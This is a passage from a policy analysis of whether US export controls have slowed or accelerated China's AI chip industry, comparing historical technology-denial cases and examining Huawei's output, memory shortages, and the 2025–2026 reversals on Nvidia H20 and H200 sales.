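The timing is also weak evidence about the effect of instability. Hoffner points out that tighter controls don't explain why Europe had not invested more in the 1980s and early 1990s, when satellites were already under ITAR. Alcatel adopted its policy only after Washington had loosened the rules and then tightened them again. The reversal may have persuaded European companies that American rules were unreliable. But Europe's space industry was also more advanced by then, and Alcatel wanted to launch on Chinese rockets, which the stricter rules prevented.

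### Computers for India, China and the Soviet Union

In the 1980s India tried to buy a powerful American Cray supercomputer, but the US government would sell it only a smaller model for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up a computing centre, C-DAC, and gave it about 300 million rupees and three years to build an alternative. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 on time, in 1991. The design was an achievement, but the machine still relied on foreign processors, which came from the British company Inmos.

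In 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Sixteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place using Chinese-designed processors and had cost about 1.8 billion yuan. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a machine of that size around it. Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway line for about a decade, so the restriction at most raised the priority of a project that was already far along.

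The Soviet Union had much less success. From around 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on advanced computers and chipmaking equipment through a committee called CoCom. The controls lasted four decades, with some easing during the détente of the 1970s. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, released in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet factories also copied Western chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a 1980s CIA study that found the Soviet copies of American microprocessors were consistently about five years behind.

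Western controls were only part of the reason the Soviet chip industry lagged. Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets rather than for quality, and there was no consumer market to pay for better chips. Miller also blames the decision to copy, which guaranteed that Soviet engineers would always work on outdated designs. Japan, which could license American technology and sell to American customers, overtook the United States in memory chips during the 1980s. This access helped Japan become independent, which decades of denial did not do for the Soviet Union, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

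### The cases compared

| Case | Denial or threat | Steady or erratic? | What the other side built | Time and cost | Does it separate instability from strictness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans, 1973 | Three-month embargo | One sudden break | Farms in Brazil | About 20 years; 68.4 billion yen | Mostly, since average supply hardly changed |
| GPS and Europe | Possible shut-off | Steady | Galileo | About 20 years to first services; $14.2 billion by one audit | No, but it shows that a steady policy may not reassure |
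| GPS and China | Possible wartime shut-off | Steady | BeiDou | 26 years to global coverage; about $10 billion | No |
| Satellites, 1999 | Arms-export licensing | Three changes in 18 years | "ITAR-free" satellites and parts | 3 years from policy to launch; cost unknown | Weakly, through the timing |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Quotas and a two-month halt | Erratic | Efficient designs; refining in Malaysia | Over 15 years and still incomplete; Japan's first package was about $1 billion | No, because both increased together |
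| India's supercomputers | Refusal of a larger Cray | Case by case | PARAM 8000, with British chips | 3 years; about 300 million rupees | No |
| China's supercomputers, 2015 | Processors for four centres | One sudden break | TaihuLight | 16 months after a decade of work; 1.8 billion yuan | No |
| Soviet computing | Best computers and chip equipment | Mostly steady for 40 years | Copies of American designs | Still about 5 years behind in the 1980s; cost unknown | No |

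### Why these cases are a poor guide to chips

Examples of export controls that backfired are easy to find because successful substitutes become famous, while cases where a country went without a technology, such as a supercomputer, get little attention. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and has been under a Western arms embargo since 1989, yet its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. The eight cases in the table can't be used to estimate how often denial leads to independence, because they were included largely for being well known. A fair estimate would require a list of all denials, including those the target accepted.

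Companies that want looser controls also have a reason to repeat these stories. American manufacturers lobbying for reform often cited the ITAR-free satellite, which was a much weaker example than they suggested.

Comparisons within one episode are more reliable, because they include industries and places that didn't respond. Alfaro and colleagues' study makes this kind of comparison, as does Réka Juhász's 2018 study of the Napoleonic Wars, when the conflict with Britain cut French regions off from British cotton yarn to different degrees. The regions that lost more access built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the difference lasted after peace returned. This is strong evidence that a temporary cut-off can create a lasting industry. But the protection lasted for years, and the study doesn't compare an erratic blockade with a steady one of the same average strength.

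Chips are also harder to replace than most of the goods in the table. Brazil needed better seeds and soil treatment to grow soybeans, and no foreign company had a monopoly on either. C-DAC could buy processors in Britain when the United States refused to sell it a Cray. A country trying to make frontier AI chips today has to get past several chokepoints, and American rules apply to many of them. The Soviet case is the closest match here because CoCom restricted chipmaking equipment as well as finished computers.

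A late substitute is also less useful in AI than in satellite navigation. Galileo was still useful when it arrived eight years late, because ships and phones needed about the same positioning service as before. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer five years behind would train models with less than a thousandth of the leaders' compute. A country that stayed five years behind, as the Soviet Union did, would not have independent frontier AI.

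The Soviet comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Soviet chipmakers sold mainly to the military and state enterprises, but a chipmaker in China today can sell to some of the world's largest internet companies and use the revenue to improve its next design.

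## Have the controls sped up or slowed China's chip industry?

US export controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced AI chips and made Chinese companies try much harder to do without foreign suppliers. Both effects are hard to measure because China was building a chip industry long before the first nationwide controls in 2022.

### The chip drive before the controls

The Chinese government set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014. It added a second of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a critique of US policy from a Washington think tank. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had been 47% larger than the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might explain the remaining 45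 billion or so. This estimate is crude, partly because China set up the second fund a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so US restrictions may have increased that fund too.

China's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, which also predates the controls. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that the city of Hefei's investment funds provided 80% of the money for the first phase in 2016. CXMT licensed much of its early technology from the patents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. Hefei had therefore funded an unprofitable memory maker for six years before the 2022 controls, and would probably have continued without them.

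China's chip industry had more trouble finding customers than money. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market because chip factories preferred foreign machines, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The government wanted domestic chips to meet 70% of Chinese demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30%.

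CSIS argues that the controls persuaded buyers to choose Chinese chipmaking machines, after decades of resisting government pressure to do so, because they now risked losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese machines' share of the domestic market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Subsidies alone don't easily explain this increase, since China had been paying them since 2014. However, most of the gain was probably in machines for older kinds of chips, where Chinese products were also improving.

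### How much AI compute Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4% as much compute as Nvidia. That figure reaches only 6% at the extremes of the estimate's uncertainty range.

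Other estimates of the number of chips vary widely, but none puts Huawei's share much higher. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a median case and a deliberately aggressive one. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that measures output in equivalents of Nvidia's newer B300 chip. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports Huawei's own plan in dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's recent Ascend chips contain two dies each, so its plan for up to 1.6 million dies would yield up to about 800,000 chips.

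| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share in comparable compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Just under 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | About 2% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of total US output |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Gulf News | Up to 1.6 million dies, including stock | Not given |

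The estimates for 2025 differed even more. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives a projection of 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. McGuire had chosen 800,000 as his aggressive case because it was twice the highest public estimate he had found. His conclusion still holds, since even that many chips would have given Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's compute, but these discrepancies are a reason to distrust confident production figures.

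Many of those chips also contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had got around the controls to obtain more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. The 910C is better evidence of how well Huawei could obtain foreign parts than of the controls pushing it into making competitive chips on the mainland, which is how ITIF interpreted the chip.

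Huawei still depends on foreign memory in 2026, though less than before. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign HBM, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 are a version of the 950 with slower memory, similar to the kind in phones, which Chinese factories can supply. This version works well for processing the user's request, but less well for generating the answer.

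If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia this year. Including the chips with slower memory raises this to roughly 2%, since 990,000 chips at half an H100 each come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The 2% figure is a fairer measure of what China could produce without foreign memory, though its factories would still use foreign machines.

### Which inputs are holding it back?

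Chinese companies imported about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for one to two million Ascend chips, in the months before the US HBM restrictions of December 2024 took effect. The buyers expected a cut-off and stockpiled, much as the theory of investment under uncertainty predicts, which delayed the effect of the control by more than a year. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

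CXMT is nowhere near replacing it. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a much higher figure from the Korean press, which reports that CXMT is converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. That would be 70,000 wafers a month, based on SemiAnalysis's forecast of 350,000 in total.

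The lower estimate looks more likely, and may even be too high. CXMT reportedly postponed HBM3, which Korean companies have long been selling, to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). Notebookcheck reports that CXMT's next product, HBM3E, has reached trial production, a stage at which hardly any of the output works. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own brand but hasn't named the maker. If the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expected to use Chinese HBM don't appear this year, Huawei's compute falls from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%.

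CXMT is moving into HBM partly because of politics. Wang and colleagues find that ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than HBM, which weakens the profit motive for switching, and they assume in their forecast that the government will press CXMT to switch. This is one of the clearer cases where a US restriction has probably brought forward Chinese production of the restricted item.

The processors come mainly from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC also gets substantially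 fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC on comparable processes. SMIC and its packaging partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

For Huawei, memory looks like a tighter limit than SMIC's factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. But factory capacity is scarce for the industry as a whole, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see it as a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that smaller designers such as Cambricon have to compete with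 Huawei and phone makers for that capacity.

More memory won't be enough for Huawei to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from less than threefold to ninefold, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In Epoch AI's very optimistic case for 2030, China would make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

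China is developing its own chipmaking equipment too. CSIS cites reports that a team including former ASML engineers has built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, partly from second-hand ASML parts. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have an EUV machine that runs reliably in a factory until after 2030. At least three Chinese companies are also developing equipment for assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

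Huawei, meanwhile, plans to stack two layers of processor to fit more transistors into the same area, a technique that depends less on restricted machines. Most of the equipment that joins the layers isn't subject to US export controls. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of this equipment, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. But the first stacked Ascend chip isn't due until 2030, and stacking large, hot AI processors is much harder than stacking the phone chips Huawei is practising on.

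### Limiting production and protecting the market

Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many good chips China can make, whatever Chinese customers are willing to pay. Controls on finished chips remove Chinese chipmakers' foreign competition. When ITIF and other critics say that US policy has helped Chinese chipmakers, they mostly mean the controls on finished chips.

Chinese chipmakers now have a protected market. *The Great Decoupling* (Park) cites the brokerage Bernstein's projection that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, and that Huawei will have about half. US policy is only part of the reason, because Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter and used 93.7% of its capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and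 hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) links these results to the captive market that US sanctions created.

Protection can't quickly raise output when factories and memory are the constraint, though, and for now much of its effect is to raise prices. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the chip had sold out by late August. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with the HBM version of the Ascend 950, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At $37,000, the B300's advantage is more than sixfold.

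Higher prices give Chinese chipmakers more money to invest, so protection could still increase production in a few years. But record profits are weak evidence that it already has. CXMT's shipments grew by only 11% in the first quarter of 2026, while its prices rose by about 57% because of a global memory shortage. SMIC's revenue also includes many older chips that the controls don't cover. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, lists power-management and specialty memory chips among the products behind SMIC's record third quarter.

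On this evidence, strict controls on machines and memory combined with loose controls on chips would do the most damage to China's chip industry. Chinese factories would struggle to improve while Nvidia took their customers. ITIF recommends something close to this, on the grounds that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." But such a policy might strengthen the Chinese AI developers that buy Huawei's chips, and Washington also wants to limit their compute. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would also be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

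### What the causal studies found

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effects of the controls from those of China's subsidies, so economists have compared restricted products or companies with similar ones that the controls didn't cover. These studies suggest that restrictions encourage innovation, but none measures the output of advanced AI chips.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, comes closest to separating the controls' effect on chip exports from their effect on machine exports. The paper tracks monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, machines and materials from January 2017 to August 2024, and compares the categories hit by four rounds of US controls with those that were not. US exports of chips to China fell by 21%. US exports of machines showed no significant change, and machine exports from other countries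 rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. European exports more than doubled.

The rise in equipment imports may not contradict the claim that machine controls limit Chinese production, because the trade categories are broad. Chinese factories bought a great deal of foreign equipment, presumably most of it for older chips, but couldn't buy an EUV machine from anyone. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the rise as a response to possible tighter restrictions. If they are right, fear of further controls increased China's manufacturing capacity, but with imported machines. Expecting stricter controls can therefore help a chip industry expand for a while without making it more independent.

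*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an older US rule. In 2006 Washington proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The study followed Chinese companies up to 2013, comparing those that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference.

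The affected companies raised their R&D spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the relevant technologies. The suppliers' increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because they had filed very few such patents before, and the share of them filing any rose by just 4.4 percentage points.

This is good evidence that cutting companies off makes them do more research, though the effect was mainly among private companies rather than state-owned ones. But a patent application doesn't show that a company can make a product, let alone mass-produce it. The study also covered a much wider range of goods than AI chips, and few would have been as hard to replace as an EUV machine. The rule stayed in force throughout the period, so Liu and colleagues measured the response to a lasting restriction.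 A private company might have spent less on research if it had expected Washington to lift the rule within months.

Research on companies on Washington's restricted lists mostly measures the harm to Americans. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers before and after their Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop those customers, and also to drop unrestricted Chinese customers. Their market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits and employment also fell. The study found no sign that they moved their supply chains to the United States or to friendly countries.

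The effect on the listed Chinese companies seems to have been smaller, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions have real costs for U.S. companies, report finds* describes it as limited. In later work, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues show that Chinese companies responded strategically. Bonnet and colleagues describe this response as a reorganisation of the companies' production chains. They also cite research finding that listed Chinese companies that relied on American imports innovated more after the restrictions, while their American suppliers innovated less.

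That last result supports one of ITIF's main arguments, that export controls cost American companies the revenue they need for research. ITIF's modelling gives less support to its claim about Chinese gains. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of this, less than companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. The model covers chips of all kinds, and US rules would stop many of those foreign companies from replacing Nvidia. Even so, the estimate suggests that China's factories could not quickly replace most of the lost American supply.

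### Acceleration or delay?

People who think the controls have backfired and people who think they are working often measure different things. CSIS looks at whether Chinese buyers have switched to domestic suppliers, which they have, after decades of reluctance. A larger market lets those suppliers learn from more customers and spend more on research. On this view, any US advantage could be temporary, and the controls may have done more to make China self-reliant than its own government's planning did.

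*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, replies that Beijing was committed to self-reliance anyway, and that the controls made it harder to achieve by withholding lithography machines, HBM and design software. If China was always going to try to replace American chips, Washington loses little by restricting those inputs and gains time. McGuire adds that Huawei's 2026 chips have less processing power than the 910C. The drop probably reflects the move from TSMC's factories to SMIC's, where large dies are harder to make, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls have sped up China's development of AI chips.

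So far, the controls have most likely reduced the amount of AI compute that Chinese companies make, while increasing the part of it that they could still make if foreign supply stopped. In 2019 TSMC was making Huawei's first Ascend 910 on one of the best manufacturing processes in the world. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept using TSMC and Korean memory, and would now be selling more and better AI chips, though it would have had to compete with Nvidia for customers. But those chips would have depended on inputs that foreign governments could withhold.

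That second effect is still small, and part of it may have other causes. CSIS finds the switch to domestic suppliers clearest in older chips, which the controls mostly don't restrict. Fear of future controls could explain this, but so could subsidies and better Chinese products. If Chinese suppliers have gained market share fastest in goods that Washington restricted or seemed likely to restrict next, the controls probably caused much of the change. If they have gained just as fast in goods that nobody expected it to restrict, industrial policy is the more likely cause.

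Huawei's output after it runs out of foreign memory will be a more direct test. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Two or three million would suggest that the controls had sped up the development of Chinese memory much more than the delay argument allows. Continued growth in the number of Ascend chips would not be enough to show this, because Nvidia's output is growing too, and the total could include chips with smuggled or slower memory.

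For chipmaking machines, the domestic share in the hardest steps is more informative than the overall share. Chinese companies already supply about 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment. A Chinese EUV machine in regular production before 2030 would seriously weaken the argument that the controls have delayed China, but another rise in sales of equipment for older chips would not.

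## How did the policy reversals change Chinese demand for domestic chips?

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in December it also allowed the much stronger H200. Chinese companies were still trying to buy far more Nvidia chips than they could get, which suggests that unreliable supply by itself had not turned them towards domestic chips. It was mainly the Chinese government that limited imports and reserved part of the market for domestic chips.

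### Buying ahead of the bans

When Chinese internet companies feared tighter controls, they ordered more American chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with about $1 billion worth due that year and the rest in 2024. New US limits took effect in November 2023 and probably blocked much of the 2024 deliveries.

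The same thing happened with the H20. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, a technology publication. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the US imposed the licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

The theory of uncertain supply predicts this stockpiling, which probably reduced demand for Huawei's chips in the short run because companies had spent the money on Nvidia's and had the computing power they needed.

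### The H20 after July 2025

Beijing intervened soon after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It asked whether anybody could track the chips or switch them off remotely, and Nvidia said nobody could. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work.

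In September the regulator also told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to the *Financial Times*. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the ban. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Competition is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because companies had ordered $16 billion of the same chip months earlier. Some buyers may have been waiting for a better Nvidia chip, but Beijing's pressure is more likely to be the main cause.

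### Ten approved buyers and few deliveries

The H200 took eight months to reach mainland China in any quantity. Geopolitical Monitor describes the US rule of January 2026 as "permission without predictability". Buyers waited to order until they could see the licence conditions and judge their chances of approval. At this stage, uncertainty about US policy was holding back purchases even though Washington had just loosened it.

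By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Washington had approved three more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

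The main obstacle to buying Nvidia H200s was now in Beijing, where China's economic planning agency has to approve each purchase, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains, citing the *Financial Times*. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s around August. Their US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

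About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland by early November, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. At the price Reuters reported in December 2025, about $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. Their combined computing power is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Running them would take roughly 800 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

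Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her announcement came a day after the new US rule on remote access and less than a week after Jensen Huang's resignation. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A Chinese company can now be unable to buy these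 chips even if both governments have approved the purchase.

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences for about ten companies, at up to 100,000 each | Up to about 1 million |
| In Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Total approvals that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Equivalent of $2.4 billion in sales, at $27,000 each | About 89,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |

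If "several" means about five companies, they obtained some 50,000 chips, well short of 89,000. The rest may have gone to less prominent buyers or be among the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia's sales figures therefore probably overstate how much computing power the reopening added on the mainland.

### Why Beijing limits imports itself

In the earlier coin-toss example, a private chipmaker would build only if the state paid it in the years when American chips were available. Beijing instead keeps most of Nvidia's chips out when Washington allows them, which costs the state less. The chipmaker then has a protected market whatever the United States does, but Chinese AI companies pay more for slower chips.

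Beijing has not closed the market completely. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). This division makes sense because training is harder than inference to move to unfamiliar chips, and inference gives Chinese chipmakers a large and growing number of customers.

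Imports can even increase domestic sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports that Beijing has made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. If that means 70 Chinese chips for every 30 foreign ones, a company that wanted 10,000 H200s would also have to buy about 23,000 Chinese chips. Under such a rule, Beijing could admit more foreign chips as domestic output grew without leaving Chinese chipmakers short of customers.

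Huawei hardly needs this help for now. Its Ascend 910C had sold out by late August, so more H200 imports would have lowered its prices more than its sales. The limits matter more to anyone building a factory that will open in 2027 or 2028. Beijing also let in the first large batches of H200s at about the time the 910C sold out, which suggests that it may admit foreign chips when domestic ones are scarce, though a single coincidence in timing is weak evidence.

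The protection depends on Beijing keeping its commitment. Beijing could reopen the market under pressure from its AI companies, and it reopened it slightly in August. Still, China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for more than a decade, while US policy on which chips Nvidia could sell there changed three times in eight months. A Chinese chipmaker planning a factory therefore has good reason to give more weight to China's long-standing goal than to current US policy.

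### What Chinese companies would rather buy

Prices in the unofficial market show how much some companies still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reports that, by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950, which does about half as many calculations a second, so the H200 costs roughly 50% more for the same computing power.

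The comparison is rough because the server price includes other parts and is only an asking price. But if buyers are paying anything close to it, they must value Nvidia's software, memory or reliability highly. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the still-banned Blackwell chips.

Chinese companies are also ordering weaker Nvidia chips that US rules still allow. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for powerful desktop computers rather than data centres, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards. The three companies' orders alone were worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026.

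The companies want fewer cards than they ordered. One person told Reuters that Nvidia had warned partners to expect only 5–10% of the quantities they requested, which gives buyers a reason to ask for more than they need. Ten percent of the three companies' orders would be about 300,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion. Beijing could still block these cards, as it did the RTX Pro 6000D. Even so, three years of reversals had not persuaded the companies to stop buying American chips.

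Until the November rule, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Renting avoided both China's import limits and US export controls because the chips never entered China. Chinese chipmakers therefore did not gain all the demand that the two governments stopped Nvidia from meeting in China, and some of it probably went to data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

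CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers also brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its central estimate is more than the number of H200s that $2.4 billion would buy.

A large Chinese AI company is therefore likely to use a mix of chips, which may include H20s from before the ban, a few thousand H200s for training, Chinese chips for inference and rented Blackwells overseas. This mix is harder to manage because software written for one kind of chip may need changes to run on another, but no single government decision can take all of the chips away.

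Tang and Tran warned in February that restricting one of these sources would move demand to the others. If the rules on renting were tightened, for instance, companies might try harder to buy or smuggle chips. In November, Washington restricted renting and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s within two days of each other. Demand for Chinese chips should therefore rise in 2027, perhaps by more than after any earlier reversal. But Huawei is short of memory, so the first effects will probably be higher prices and more smuggling.

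### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia and some American officials argue that the best way to slow China's chip industry is to sell American chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

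The argument has a reasonable basis. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips usually write for its CUDA software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting their code. Nvidia's sales also deprive Huawei of revenue and customers who would report faults. Washington could later use this dependence as leverage. Nvidia's dominance of the Chinese market before the controls shows that companies did become dependent when they could buy freely.

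The sales since July 2025 have been far too small to have the same effect. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, which is an exaggeration given the $2.4 billion of sales that followed. But 10,000 chips are too few to make a company the size of ByteDance dependent on Nvidia. Even if Washington approved more buyers, Beijing would still decide how many chips they received.

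Tang and Tran similarly find that the H200 decision did not appear to change China's push to replace foreign chips. They suggest that the imports may serve as a "temporary bridge", giving Chinese developers computing power while domestic factories expand. If that is right, H200 sales could help China become independent, because its AI companies would stay competitive in the meantime and later be better customers for Huawei. The licence terms may also discourage dependence, since Tang and Tran point out that closer checks on who uses the chips raise fears of espionage, which gives a country another reason to want its own.

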